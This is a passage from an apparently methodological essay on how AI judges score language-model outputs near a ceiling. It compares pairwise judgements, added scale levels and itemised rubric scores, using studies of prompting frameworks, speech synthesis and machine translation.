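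For GA, the old 5 could stay as it is, with two new levels above it:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Unchanged: the output fits the user's needs and is ready to use |
| 6 | The output also deals with an important need or objection that the user didn't mention |
| 7 | In addition, a specialist who knows the user's situation can suggest no change that would matter |

A report on China's electric car market might get a 5 for giving executives the figures they need to decide whether to enter. It might get a 6 if it also identified the strongest reason to stay out. The description of level 5 would no longer include the word "perfect", because an output could score higher.

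The new levels need to describe differences that a judge can check, because stronger adjectives alone may achieve little. In the rubrics used by Girrbach and colleagues, the top level already required a "flawless" response that set the highest possible standard, yet the judges' scores still bunched near the top.

Wording does affect how often a judge gives the maximum, though. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scored programming answers on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. When the prompt only listed the permitted scores, the judge gave the maximum to 11.4% of the answers. When the prompt reserved 7.2 for "a fully correct, perfect answer", the share rose to 65.7%, presumably because many of the answers seemed to have no faults. That is a reason to define GA's top levels by what the output adds for the user rather than by the absence of faults.

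Keeping the old levels also makes the new scale easier to check. If the judge applies levels 1 to 5 as before, the share of outputs scoring 5 or higher should match the old share of 5s. Suppose 95% of outputs used to get a 5. On the new scale, 50% might get a 5, 35% a 6 and 10% a 7, which adds up to 95%. If only 80% score 5 or higher, the new levels have made the judge stricter about the old ones.

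A second round of ratings would show whether the new distinctions are stable. If an output gets a 7 the first time and a 5 the second, the extra levels mostly reflect the judge's inconsistency. Stable scores could still reflect the wrong thing, such as extra length, so people should also check whether the outputs scored 7 are better than those scored 5.

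## Do side-by-side judgements show what separate ratings hide?

A judge that sees two market reports together can say which one serves the user better, even if both would have earned a 5. This is a pairwise judgement, whereas GA is a pointwise rating, in which the judge scores each output on its own. Pairwise judging often reveals differences that ratings miss, but it can also make a judge more sensitive to things that don't matter, such as which report is longer.

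### A contest with no top score

Unlike a GA rating, a pairwise judgement has no top cut-point beyond which better quality stops counting. The judge picks whichever output has the higher latent quality, so only the difference between them matters. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone described this idea mathematically in 1927. If each method's outputs have normally distributed latent quality, then:

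P(method 1 beats method 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the methods' mean latent qualities, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. For the earlier improvement of half a standard deviation, the fraction is 0.5 ÷ √2 = 0.354, and Φ(0.354) is 0.638, so the better method wins about 64% of the time, whether the means are 0 and 0.5 or 4.0 and 4.5.

A win rate approaches its 100% limit only when one method is much better than the other, not just because both are good.

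The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, is more common in research on language models. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, give it as:

P(method 1 beats method 2) = e^z₁ ÷ (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

Each method has a strength, z, and software finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. This puts several methods on one scale. Suppose RISEN beat CO-STAR 64% of the time and CO-STAR beat 5W3H equally often. Each gap in strength would be 0.57, and the gap between RISEN and 5W3H would be 1.13, so RISEN should beat 5W3H 76% of the time. Thurstone's model gives the same win rate to the nearest percentage point.

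### A hundred pairs

To detect a 64% win rate with 80% power, a researcher needs about 100 pairs, if the judge perceives quality without added noise and the pairs are independent. Each pair uses one output from each method, so this number is comparable with the earlier ones for GA ratings:

| Latent means | Outputs per method, GA ratings | Outputs per method, pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 69 | 100 |
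| 3.0 and 3.5 | 350 | 100 |
| 4.0 and 4.5 | 2,550 | 100 |

Near the top of the scale, pairwise judging needs less than a third as many outputs as separate ratings do. Ratings are the better choice in the middle of the scale, because a pairwise verdict doesn't record how far apart the outputs are.

Pairs can do better still because both outputs come from the same task. If differences in task difficulty account for half of the variation in latent quality, that half cancels out. The win rate then rises to 69%, and about 50 pairs are enough.

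A researcher could try side-by-side judgements even on Claude's Chinese outputs, where all three frameworks had perfect scores. But with only 60 pairs of CO-STAR and RISEN outputs, the test would reliably detect only a win rate of about 68% or more. Showing that two methods are nearly equal, with a true win rate between 45% and 55%, would take about 860 independent pairs, even if the methods were exactly equal.

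### Ties that a second look resolved

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested how well AI judges choose among several answers to the same prompt. Each of 5,000 user prompts had four answers from Meta's Llama models. Two came from an identical setup, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5 rated each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with a stored reference score for each answer.

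GPT-5 used only about 20 different score values, and 66.5% of the pairs tied, compared with 16.1% in the reference scores. Landesberg measured how much this harmed selection using recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves. If a random answer has an average quality of 0.70 and the best answer 0.80, a judge whose choices average 0.72 has a recovery of 20%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

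The usual check, correlating GPT-5's ratings with the reference scores, would not have revealed this problem. The correlation across all answers was 0.47, which looks respectable, but much of that came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly on 7,000 pairs:

| Method | Ties | Correct when not tied | Recovery |
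|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise judgements | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which made them easy to judge. These pairs inflate the recovery figures, so comparing the rows is more informative than reading either value alone.

In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 rated both answers equally but the reference scores differed. When asked to compare the answers directly, GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and chose correctly 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with scores far apart. By comparison, when Girrbach and colleagues gave judges a 10-point scale instead of a 5-point one, correct orderings rose only slightly more than wrong ones. The two studies used different judges and answers, but the gap between their results is large enough to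 suggest that GPT-5 could detect differences between answers that its ratings didn't show.

The tie rate was low partly because the instructions told the judge it had to choose unless the answers were truly indistinguishable. Landesberg doesn't mention showing each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first or second answer may have caused some of the errors.

### Four candidates instead of two

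Landesberg also found a case in which pairwise judging did worse. With four answers to each prompt, the judge either rated each one or compared all six possible pairs. Landesberg also simulated a cheaper version with four comparisons, to match the cost of the ratings. These are the recovery rates:

| Judge | Prompts | Four ratings | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
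| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons used more than twice as much text as the ratings and still did worse. An earlier analysis of 3,741 prompts had suggested that comparisons did better, with recovery rising from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg calls that result exploratory.

The samples of 40 and 100 prompts are small. GPT-5's ratings also did far better here than in the main test, so ties can't have hurt them as much. Perhaps comparisons help when ratings tie, but their own mistakes matter more when the ratings already separate the answers.

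The result on 7,000 pairs is more relevant to prompting methods, because a researcher who compares CO-STAR with RISEN wants to know which does better on average, not which output to choose for each task. Random mistakes on individual tasks lower the better method's win rate toward 50%, but not below it.

### Fifteen models that nearly tied on ratings

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both separate ratings and side-by-side judgements on the same outputs. They gave 15 language models 988 sets of inconclusive evidence, such as fragments of server logs, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. An AI judge rated the outputs from 1 to 5 on up to six criteria. In the three scientific fields, 95% to 98% of the ratings were 4 or higher, and in every field the models' averages fell within one point of each other.

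In pairwise judging, the strongest models won about 71% of their contests and the weakest won 9%. Zhong and colleagues report that pairwise judging spread the models out 430 to 725 times as much as ratings did. That ratio divides points on the pairwise scale by points on the 1-to-5 scale, so it depends on the choice of units. Multiplying all the pairwise strengths by ten would make the ratio ten times as large, even though the judgements would be the same.

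Human experts provide better evidence. They judged 1,500 of the pairs, and their ranking of the models closely matched the AI judge's (0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much lower in biomedicine, at 0.53. But the experts also judged pairs, so their agreement with the AI judge doesn't show that they would have found the separate ratings less accurate.

*GenArena* (2026) checked this more directly, using image editing. A small AI judge rated pairs of images where researchers knew which image people preferred. Its ratings tied on 23.5% of the pairs and favored the image people liked less on 18.2%.

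### What translators found in whole documents

Machine translation researchers faced a similar problem in 2018, when a Microsoft team reported that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. Bilingual crowd workers had rated single sentences on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average ratings for human and machine translations didn't differ significantly.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested the claim with professional translators, who saw both versions side by side and could call a tie. One group judged which version better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, and another judged which was better English:

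| Question | Text shown | Verdicts for the human version, ties excluded | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) | No |
| Meaning | Whole documents | 104 of 178 (58%) | Yes |
| English | Single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) | Yes |
| English | Whole documents | 99 of 143 (69%) | Yes |

Comparing single sentences side by side didn't reveal a difference in how well the translations preserved meaning. The difference appeared only when translators saw whole documents. In one article, the machine translated an app's name in three different ways, which nobody could notice from a single sentence. When translators judged the English, they did find a gap even in single sentences, but the original raters had judged meaning, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

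When scoring goal alignment (GA), Peng's judge read only the first 8,000 characters of each output. If CO-STAR and RISEN reports differ mainly in their conclusions, a judge comparing the truncated reports side by side would miss that difference, just as a judge rating them separately would.

### When synthetic speech reached the ceiling

Speech researchers have long used a five-point rating much like GA. Listeners rate recordings from 1 to 5, and the average is called the mean opinion score. As synthetic voices approached human quality, the scores bunched together, and researchers added comparative tests. In the most common one, a listener hears two versions and rates the difference from −3 to 3.

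Side-by-side judgements could reveal small improvements. In *VITS2* (2023), a new speech system scored 0.09 points higher than its predecessor when the two were rated separately. In direct comparison, its advantage was 0.201 ± 0.105, a range that excludes zero. The two scales have different units, so the larger number doesn't mean a larger improvement.

Methods that tie near the ceiling can also tie in side-by-side judgements, because they may be about equally good. *NaturalSpeech* (2022) reported average ratings of 4.56 for its system and 4.58 for human recordings, and a difference of −0.01 when listeners compared them directly (p = 0.69).

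Another approach was to keep the five-point scale and remove the weaker systems. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) began with a test of 187 systems, including some human recordings. Among the top 11, only 2 of the 55 pairs differed significantly. When new listeners heard only those 11, 25 of the pairs did. Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear, so without bad recordings to compare against, they gave some of these good ones a 1. One system's average fell by 1.28 points.

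Some of the new differences may come from the smaller test's design. Each listener rated 16 recordings per system instead of one, and repeated ratings from the same person aren't independent. Cooper and Yamagishi also warn that a narrow range of quality can make a small difference look large, and they describe pairwise comparison as an extreme case of this "zooming in".

AI judges usually can't adjust their scale this way. DeepSeek-V3 rated each of Peng's outputs in a separate call, so removing the plain requests from the experiment wouldn't have changed its scores for CO-STAR or RISEN. To get the same effect, a researcher has to show the judge the outputs together.

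Ranking the best systems automatically is still difficult. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) asked teams to build software that predicts how listeners would rank only the top systems. A later review, *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025), reports that several teams beat the baseline, but that performance was well below what had been possible with the original ratings.

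### First place, length and other distractions

A judge may favor whichever output comes first. If it did so in 60% of pairs and CO-STAR always came first, CO-STAR would appear to beat an equally good framework. The standard remedy is to show each pair in both orders and either count a win only when the same output wins both times or average the two verdicts. This can bring back many ties. Yu and colleagues found that 24% to 45% of their small models' pairwise verdicts changed with the order. These ties are still useful because they show that the judge had no stable preference.

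Swapping the order doesn't help if a judge favors long reports or a confident tone, since the longer report stays longer in either position. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, argue that pairwise judging amplifies such biases. They tested judges on ordinary chatbot answers and on trick pairs, in which one answer looks good but doesn't follow the instructions. The table shows how often judges agreed with people:

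| Judge | Ordinary answers: ratings | Ordinary answers: pairwise | Trick pairs: ratings | Trick pairs: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Pairwise judging did better than separate ratings on ordinary answers but worse on the trick pairs, where it trailed by 16 percentage points with the weakest judge and 2 with GPT-4o. However, Jeong and colleagues used plain ratings for the ordinary answers and probability-weighted scores, which rarely tie, for the trick pairs. Some of the reversal may therefore come from the advantage this gave ratings on the trick pairs.

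Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a larger contrast in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. Adding superficial features that a judge liked reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores. The separate scores may have been more stable partly because of the same insensitivity that makes them unhelpful near a ceiling. If two reports both get a 5, neither a superficial nor a real improvement to one of them can change the result.

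*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI judges that rate speech, shows both effects. Adding a second of silence to each end of a recording barely changed one judge's ratings, but in direct comparisons that judge chose the padded version only about 7% of the time. It had evidently detected the silence, and the comparison turned a trivial difference into a nearly unanimous result.

Length could bias the comparison of the three frameworks, because only 5W3H has a separate field for it. Putting the required length in the gold intent would give every framework the same target. A researcher could also recalculate the win rate using only pairs in which the two outputs are similar in length. If RISEN wins 60% of all pairs but 50% of those, length may explain its lead.

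Jeong and colleagues also propose having the judge analyze each answer separately, then compare the two with both analyses in view. They had examined 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 the judge correctly described the worse answer's faults before choosing it anyway. On the trick pairs, the new method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1% and GPT-4's from 77.7% to 80.9%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary answers by at most about three percentage points. A GA judge could likewise describe how well each report meets the gold intent before comparing them.

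### Winners that may not exist

A judge that has to choose may pick a winner even when there is no real difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The same judges rated the answers separately, giving averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. They still picked winners in the comparisons, but on average 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the majority for that question, and on one question 56% did.

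Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can amplify differences that are weak or don't exist. But a ceiling would also tend to produce averages like 9.3 and 9.4, so these scores can't show that the answers were equally good. Yagubyan didn't compare the verdicts with human preferences. Landesberg checked GPT-5's preferences between tied answers against an outside standard, and most were correct.

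Inconsistent verdicts make pairwise judging less efficient. If 13.6% of verdicts flip at random, a win rate of 64% falls to about 60%, and the number of pairs needed rises from 100 to about 190. Yagubyan found that a question needed 11 repetitions, on average, before its majority verdict had a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50 trials. That matters when choosing between two particular answers. To compare prompting methods, it would usually be better to use those calls on new tasks, since repeating one comparison doesn't show how the methods do on other tasks.

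A useful control is to compare a method with itself. The researcher runs the same CO-STAR prompt twice on each task and has the judge compare the two outputs in both orders. Neither run can be better because of its prompting method, so the results show what the judge does when there is no such difference to find:

| Result of comparing CO-STAR with CO-STAR | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The output shown first wins well over half the time | The judge has an order bias |
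| The verdict often changes when the order changes | Many preferences are unstable |
| The judge consistently picks a winner in most pairs | Decisive verdicts don't show that two methods differ |

The last result need not be a mistake, because two runs of the same prompt can produce a better and a worse report. But if the judge is equally decisive when it compares CO-STAR with RISEN, only the win rate can show whether one is better. In 95% of such controls with 200 independent pairs, the first run should win between about 43% and 57% of the time. A 55% win rate for CO-STAR against RISEN would therefore be within the range expected by chance.

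This control can't detect a preference for length or style, because both outputs come from the same prompt. To detect one, the researcher can compare a report with a padded copy of itself. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes a similar design, which uses pairs of equivalent answers where only one has decorations such as source titles or citation markers, and records how often each version wins and how often they tie. The design also includes pairs with a real but moderate difference in quality, to catch a judge that avoids bias only by calling every pair a tie.

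### A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A

Like the threshold model, the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models place every output on a single scale from worse to better, so under these models circular preferences can come only from noise. But GA combines several kinds of fit. If one report is best on audience, another on depth and a third on format, each could beat one of the others and lose to the other.

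Circular preferences are fairly rare with good judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared answers from groups of three models. When GPT-4-Turbo judged, 4.0% of cases were circular if the models clearly differed in ability and 8.5% if all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% however close the models were. Coin tosses would produce a circle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge did little better than chance.

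Other studies found a similar range. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which used long answers to questions, found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found rates of only 0.8% to 4.1% for summaries, but the circles were concentrated in a few documents, typically those whose summaries differed only slightly. Circles may therefore also be more common when prompting methods nearly tie.

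More repetitions may not solve the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a stricter condition that both models imply. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. Every language model tested violated this condition on every dataset, by more than random noise around a single ranking could explain.

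Averaging over many tasks helps more. When Xu and colleagues combined verdicts from the whole test set and showed every pair in both orders, they found no circles among the 20 models' overall win rates. The win rates still didn't fit a single scale perfectly, and the ranking depended on which model served as the common opponent. They therefore recommend comparing every model with every other one. Three frameworks need only three win rates, which a researcher can publish alongside any Bradley-Terry ranking.

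### The cost of comparing everything

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of methods. Rating Peng's three frameworks takes 1,620 calls to the judge, and comparing all three pairs in both orders takes 3,240. For all six kinds of prompt, rating takes 3,240 calls and comparing pairs takes 16,200. Each pairwise call also includes two reports instead of one.

With many methods, a researcher can compare some of the pairs and use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the rest. Xu and colleagues propose comparing each new method with others of similar strength. The number of methods each new one is compared with then grows slowly as the total increases.

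Pairwise judging isn't always worth the extra cost. Licht and colleagues used language models to measure qualities of political texts, such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. Pairwise judgements gave better measurements than plain ratings, but probability-weighted ratings did as well as pairwise judgements or better, at a lower cost. The reference scores came from people's pairwise judgements, which if anything should have favored the pairwise method. But the texts covered a wide range, so the study doesn't show that weighted ratings would also work for outputs that all score 5.

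### What a win is worth

A win rate shows how often one method is better, not by how much. If every RISEN report were identical to the CO-STAR report except for one extra useful sentence, a perfect judge would give RISEN a 100% win rate, even if the improvement were too small for any user to care about. A method can also win when both reports are useless, because its report only has to be less bad. The GA rating, despite its faults, would show that both were useless.

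Some researchers therefore ask judges for more than a winner. Zhong and colleagues let their judge call one output better or significantly better, and kept separate ratings to record absolute quality. Speech researchers also use a test in which listeners hear several versions of a sentence together with a high-quality recording and score each from 1 to 100. According to *Predicting pairwise preferences between TTS audio stimuli using parallel ratings data* (2022), this test is more sensitive to small differences than separate ratings. A GA judge could likewise score the CO-STAR, RISEN and 5W3H reports side by side, with a report of known quality for comparison.

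The comparison could also include a familiar difference as a reference. CO-STAR averaged about half a GA point more than the plain request, whose scores were not limited by the ceiling. If judges preferred CO-STAR to the plain request 80% of the time and RISEN to CO-STAR 54% of the time, readers would have some idea of how much smaller the second difference was.

Win rates can also hide failures. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, Method B had a higher latent mean than Method A but twice the spread, and its average GA was lower. B would win about 62% of pairwise comparisons, correctly showing that it is better on average. But about 9% of B's outputs would score below 5, compared with 2% of A's. A company that sends reports to clients without checking them might reasonably choose A, even though it loses most of the comparisons.

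## Do itemised scores and harder tasks separate the methods again?

Itemised scoring rates an output separately on each part of the user's goal, such as audience, purpose and length, then combines the scores. Using harder tasks keeps the same scale but gives every method more chances to fail. Either change can leave room for differences between methods to show, but itemised scores can also cluster near the maximum, and carelessly chosen hard tasks can determine which method scores best.

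### Removing one part of the prompt at a time

In May 2026, Peng used itemised scores to look for faults in outputs that had received a 5 for GA. The study had 30 tasks, ten each from travel, business and technical writing. Each task had a full 5W3H prompt and seven versions that each left out a different part, but never the "what". Six models answered in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, for 2,880 outputs in all.

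After giving each output a GA score, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the full prompt and gave each part of the intent a 0, 0.5 or 1. The itemised score is a weighted average of these, from 0 to 1:

itemised score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₈f₈

Here f is the score for one part and w is its weight, which depended on the type of task.

In Chinese, 84.7% of outputs got a 5 for GA, but about three in ten of those 5s (25.7% of all Chinese outputs) came with an itemised score below 0.8. In English, 58.6% of outputs had both a 5 and an itemised score below 0.8, counting only the 634 of 720 outputs with a usable pair of scores. One business report got a 5 and an itemised score of 0.6, although it contained neither of the two methods of analysis that the full prompt specified.

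With equal weights, an output would have to miss the equivalent of two whole parts to score below 0.8. So the itemised score separates outputs that tie on GA, but it is harder to show that it ranks them correctly.

### What two people thought of the 5s

Peng had two people rate 60 of the outputs without knowing the judge's scores or which version of the prompt had produced them. One rater knew 5W3H and the other had never used it. The table gives the average of their ratings:

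| Outputs | Number | Judge's GA | People's GA | Judge's itemised score | People's itemised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA of 5, itemised score below 0.8 | 25 | 5.00 | 3.12 | 0.702 | 0.598 |
| GA of 5, itemised score of 0.9 or more | 15 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.895 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 10 | 4.90 | 3.90 | 0.852 | 0.719 |
| GA of 3 or less | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.720 | 0.616 |

(The 0.895 is below that group's own cutoff, perhaps because the column ignores the weights.)

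People rated the first group 1.88 points lower than the judge did, and Peng presents this as confirmation that the gaps are real faults. But people also rated the second group 1.10 points lower, though the judge had found hardly any gaps there. Only the difference of 0.78 points is specific to outputs with gaps, which is still sizable on a five-point scale. This difference was larger for the rater who had never used 5W3H (0.93) than for the one who had (0.63), so familiarity with the template doesn't explain it.

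The correlations are less convincing. Human and model ratings correlated at 0.695 on the itemised scores but only 0.251 on GA. Peng had picked the 60 outputs using those same two scores, and the table implies that 49 of them had a GA of exactly 5, so GA varied too little for a strong correlation. The itemised scores came mostly from the two ends of their range, which tends to raise a correlation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a 2026 paper on reliability statistics, warns against crediting a judge with a figure that partly reflects the choice of samples.

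The 0.695 also measures agreement between the judge's itemised scores and people's itemised scores. It shows that they broadly agreed about which parts of the specification an output met, but not that meeting more parts made the output more useful. The table has better evidence on usefulness. People gave a 3.90 to the two groups with high itemised scores and about 3 to the two with low ones. Four group averages are few, but they favor itemised scoring over the judge's GA.

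The raters are also a weak standard, because they agreed on GA hardly more than by chance (a kappa of 0.006, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their itemised scores correlated at 0.478, which looks far better, but kappa counts only exact matches, while a correlation also gives credit for near misses. The raters were research collaborators, and Peng is the founder and chief executive of the company behind 5W3H. The paper does not say whether the raters read the full prompt before scoring GA. If they did, they may have marked outputs down for missing details that the judge had not yet seen.

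### Whose intent was it?

Software from Peng's company wrote the full 5W3H prompt, which served as the gold intent. The published example asks for a five-day guide to New York. Its intended readers are first-time and returning tourists, solo travelers, couples, families with older children, and small groups of friends, which covers almost everyone. It also asks for 15 to 20 attractions, 10 to 15 restaurants and 3,000 to 4,000 words. A guide that covered 12 attractions well would lose points for "how much", even if no traveler minded. This standard would favor 5W3H over CO-STAR, which has no field for such quantities.

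Peng's design also tests the itemised score, because the researcher knows which part each prompt lacked. Peng predicted that removing a part would lower both the itemised score and a simpler score for whether the output covered that part at all. The coverage score fell as predicted in 83% of tests in Chinese, 89% in English and 78% in Japanese, but the itemised score fell in only 17%, 0% and 22%. Peng concludes that models fill the missing slot with generic content that doesn't match what the user wanted. As worded, though, the results suggest the opposite, since the score for coverage usually fell and the score for matching the intent usually didn't.

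The itemised score is meant to measure missing intent, yet it also changed very little on average when intent was left out of the prompt. Peng split the 2,520 outputs from incomplete prompts at an itemised score of 0.7. The 795 outputs at or above that score averaged 0.118 higher than with the full prompt, and the other 1,725 averaged 0.061 lower. Together these imply an average change of about −0.005. Perhaps a shorter prompt made the remaining parts easier to satisfy, or the judge gave generic content half marks.

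Much of the shortfall must therefore come from parts that the prompt did state. The judge gave even the ten outputs from full prompts an average of only 0.852. This is a useful finding about the models, but not the one the study was designed to make.

### A second ceiling

An itemised score can also saturate, as GA does. In another experiment, Peng varied how much emphasis the prompt gave each part. "Matched" weights reflected Peng's view of what matters for the task, and "swapped" weights exchanged the weights of the most and least important parts.

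| Weights in the prompt | Average itemised score | Headroom | Average satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.971 | 0.029 | 4.03 |
| Equal | 0.994 | 0.006 | 3.96 |
| Randomly distorted by up to 30% | 0.980 | 0.020 | 3.97 |
| Swapped | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2.17 |

Peng concludes that moderate misweighting does little harm to models' output and that completeness matters more than precise emphasis. But the first three average itemised scores are so close to 1 that they could hardly have differed, even if matched weights had produced much better reports than equal ones.

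The satisfaction scores are better evidence for Peng's conclusion, because they were well below 5 and still differed by no more than 0.07. However, each condition used its own weights to calculate satisfaction, so a prompt with distorted priorities was partly judged by those priorities. The averages also hide larger changes. With equal weights, satisfaction with Kimi's technical outputs fell from 3.50 to 2.50, while DeepSeek-V3's business outputs stayed at 5.00, though each of these figures comes from only about five tasks.

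The itemised score can be high even when satisfaction is low. Kimi's business outputs averaged 0.988 on the itemised score with swapped weights, slightly more than with equal weights (0.979), yet satisfaction fell from 3.67 with matched weights to 2.17 with swapped weights.

Other itemised rubrics have also shown ceiling effects. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), an AI judge scored teaching materials from several systems on a list of criteria, and every system came close to the maximum on some of them. The largest gap between systems was under 7% of the scale. Expert teachers described clear differences in creativity and usefulness, which the rubric didn't cover.

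### When eight scores are worth one

Itemised scoring helps with the ceiling mainly because an output has to satisfy every item to get the maximum score. It also allows more distinct scores. Eight equally weighted parts scored 0, 0.5 or 1 can produce 17 different averages, compared with five possible GA scores, and unequal weights allow many more. But extra levels below the top do little to reduce a ceiling effect, as the threshold model showed.

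How much itemised scoring helps depends on whether the items fail together. Suppose there are eight items, and 90% of outputs fully satisfy any given one. If the failures are independent, only 43% of outputs satisfy all eight (0.9⁸ = 0.43). If the same outputs fail every item, 90% get a perfect score, the same as with a single item.

The earlier formula for how much several outputs from one task are worth also gives a rough answer for items:

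| Correlation between items | What eight items are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Averaging correlated items can still cancel some of a judge's random errors if the items correlate because good reports tend to be good in every way. But they may also correlate because judges form one overall impression and repeat it for each item, which psychologists call a halo effect.

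*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 between three sub-scores that language models gave to university students' work. By the formula, the three sub-scores gave little more information than one. Together they explained 61% to 64% of the variation in the instructors' grades, and the correlations imply that the score for coverage and accuracy would have explained about as much alone. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria correlated less strongly, at 0.45 to 0.74, and each affected some decisions about whether to accept a report.

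Scoring each item in a separate call may reduce the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used separate calls in its main runs for that reason. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), five judges received a separate prompt for each of six qualities of a business report, and the correlations between the six scores ranged from about −0.16 to 0.21. Low correlations don't prove that the judges measured six different things, because random scores would be uncorrelated too. The halo effect also varies considerably between judges. In the Brazilian essay study, *LLM Judges as Raters*, a measure of halo that allows for real differences between essays averaged 0.26 across 12 models but ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

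### Other ways to itemise

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND compared five ways of using a rubric. They used five language models as judges and up to four sets of work that experts had already marked: school essays, chatbot replies to harmful requests, biology answers, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. In the simplest method, the judge received the whole rubric in one prompt and gave one score. The last column shows how often each alternative came closer than this method to the experts' marks, across combinations of judge and test set.

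| Alternative to a single rubric | How it works | Closer to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten rubric | A language model makes the rubric more detailed | 3 of 20 |
| List of items | The judge answers yes or no for each item in a separate call, and software adds up the answers | 3 of 10 |
| Decomposed criteria | A language model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and sub-criteria | 0 of 10 |
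| Automatic optimization | Software adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples | 1 of 20 |

Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but some are not. For GPT-4.1 on the harmful requests, itemising the criteria raised the average error from 10% of the scale to 24%. Itemising did better only on the biology answers, and only with the three smaller or cheaper judges. Dev and colleagues suggest that larger models can already handle several criteria at once. The experts had also marked the biology answers from lists of criteria but given each essay one overall mark, so itemising may work best when the experts' marking is itemised too.

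The experiment measured accuracy, which is different from the ability to separate good methods from better ones. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that more structure makes a judge better.

Itemising didn't widen the gaps between systems in Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues' *Prosa* (2026), either. They scored 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, first with one overall rating and then with about 13 yes-or-no criteria per conversation. Neighbouring models in the ranking were 2.24 points apart on a 100-point scale with overall ratings and 2.22 with the criteria. Agreement between judges did improve. The two judges who disagreed most under overall ratings gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank, but they agreed on 14 when they used the criteria.

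The content of the items matters more than their format. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges applied the same six checks as a checklist, as a paragraph and as 1-to-5 scores, and passed 95.8%, 97.9% and 95.8% of correct reports. With a different, automatically generated checklist, they passed at most 4.2%. Without any checks, the judges passed every correct report, and one also passed every report that omitted a finding, because it had not been told to look for omissions. Itemised scores can separate the methods only if the items require something that some outputs lack, and splitting GA's current definition of a 5 into eight checkboxes would probably leave most boxes ticked.

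Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, use a scale close to GA. They test whether a chatbot's advice helps with what the user asked or only offers comfort. Their goal-fidelity score runs from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The reply abandons the goal |
| 1 | It names the goal but offers nothing to act on |
| 2 | It helps but leaves out something critical |
| 3 | The user could act on it without further help |

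Two more scores measure whether the reply addresses facts that make the goal unrealistic, and how far reassurance has replaced substance. Ariel and Laban never average the three scores, because practical detail could then make up for ignoring the one fact that rules out the plan, such as high-interest credit card debt when someone asks which cryptocurrency to buy.

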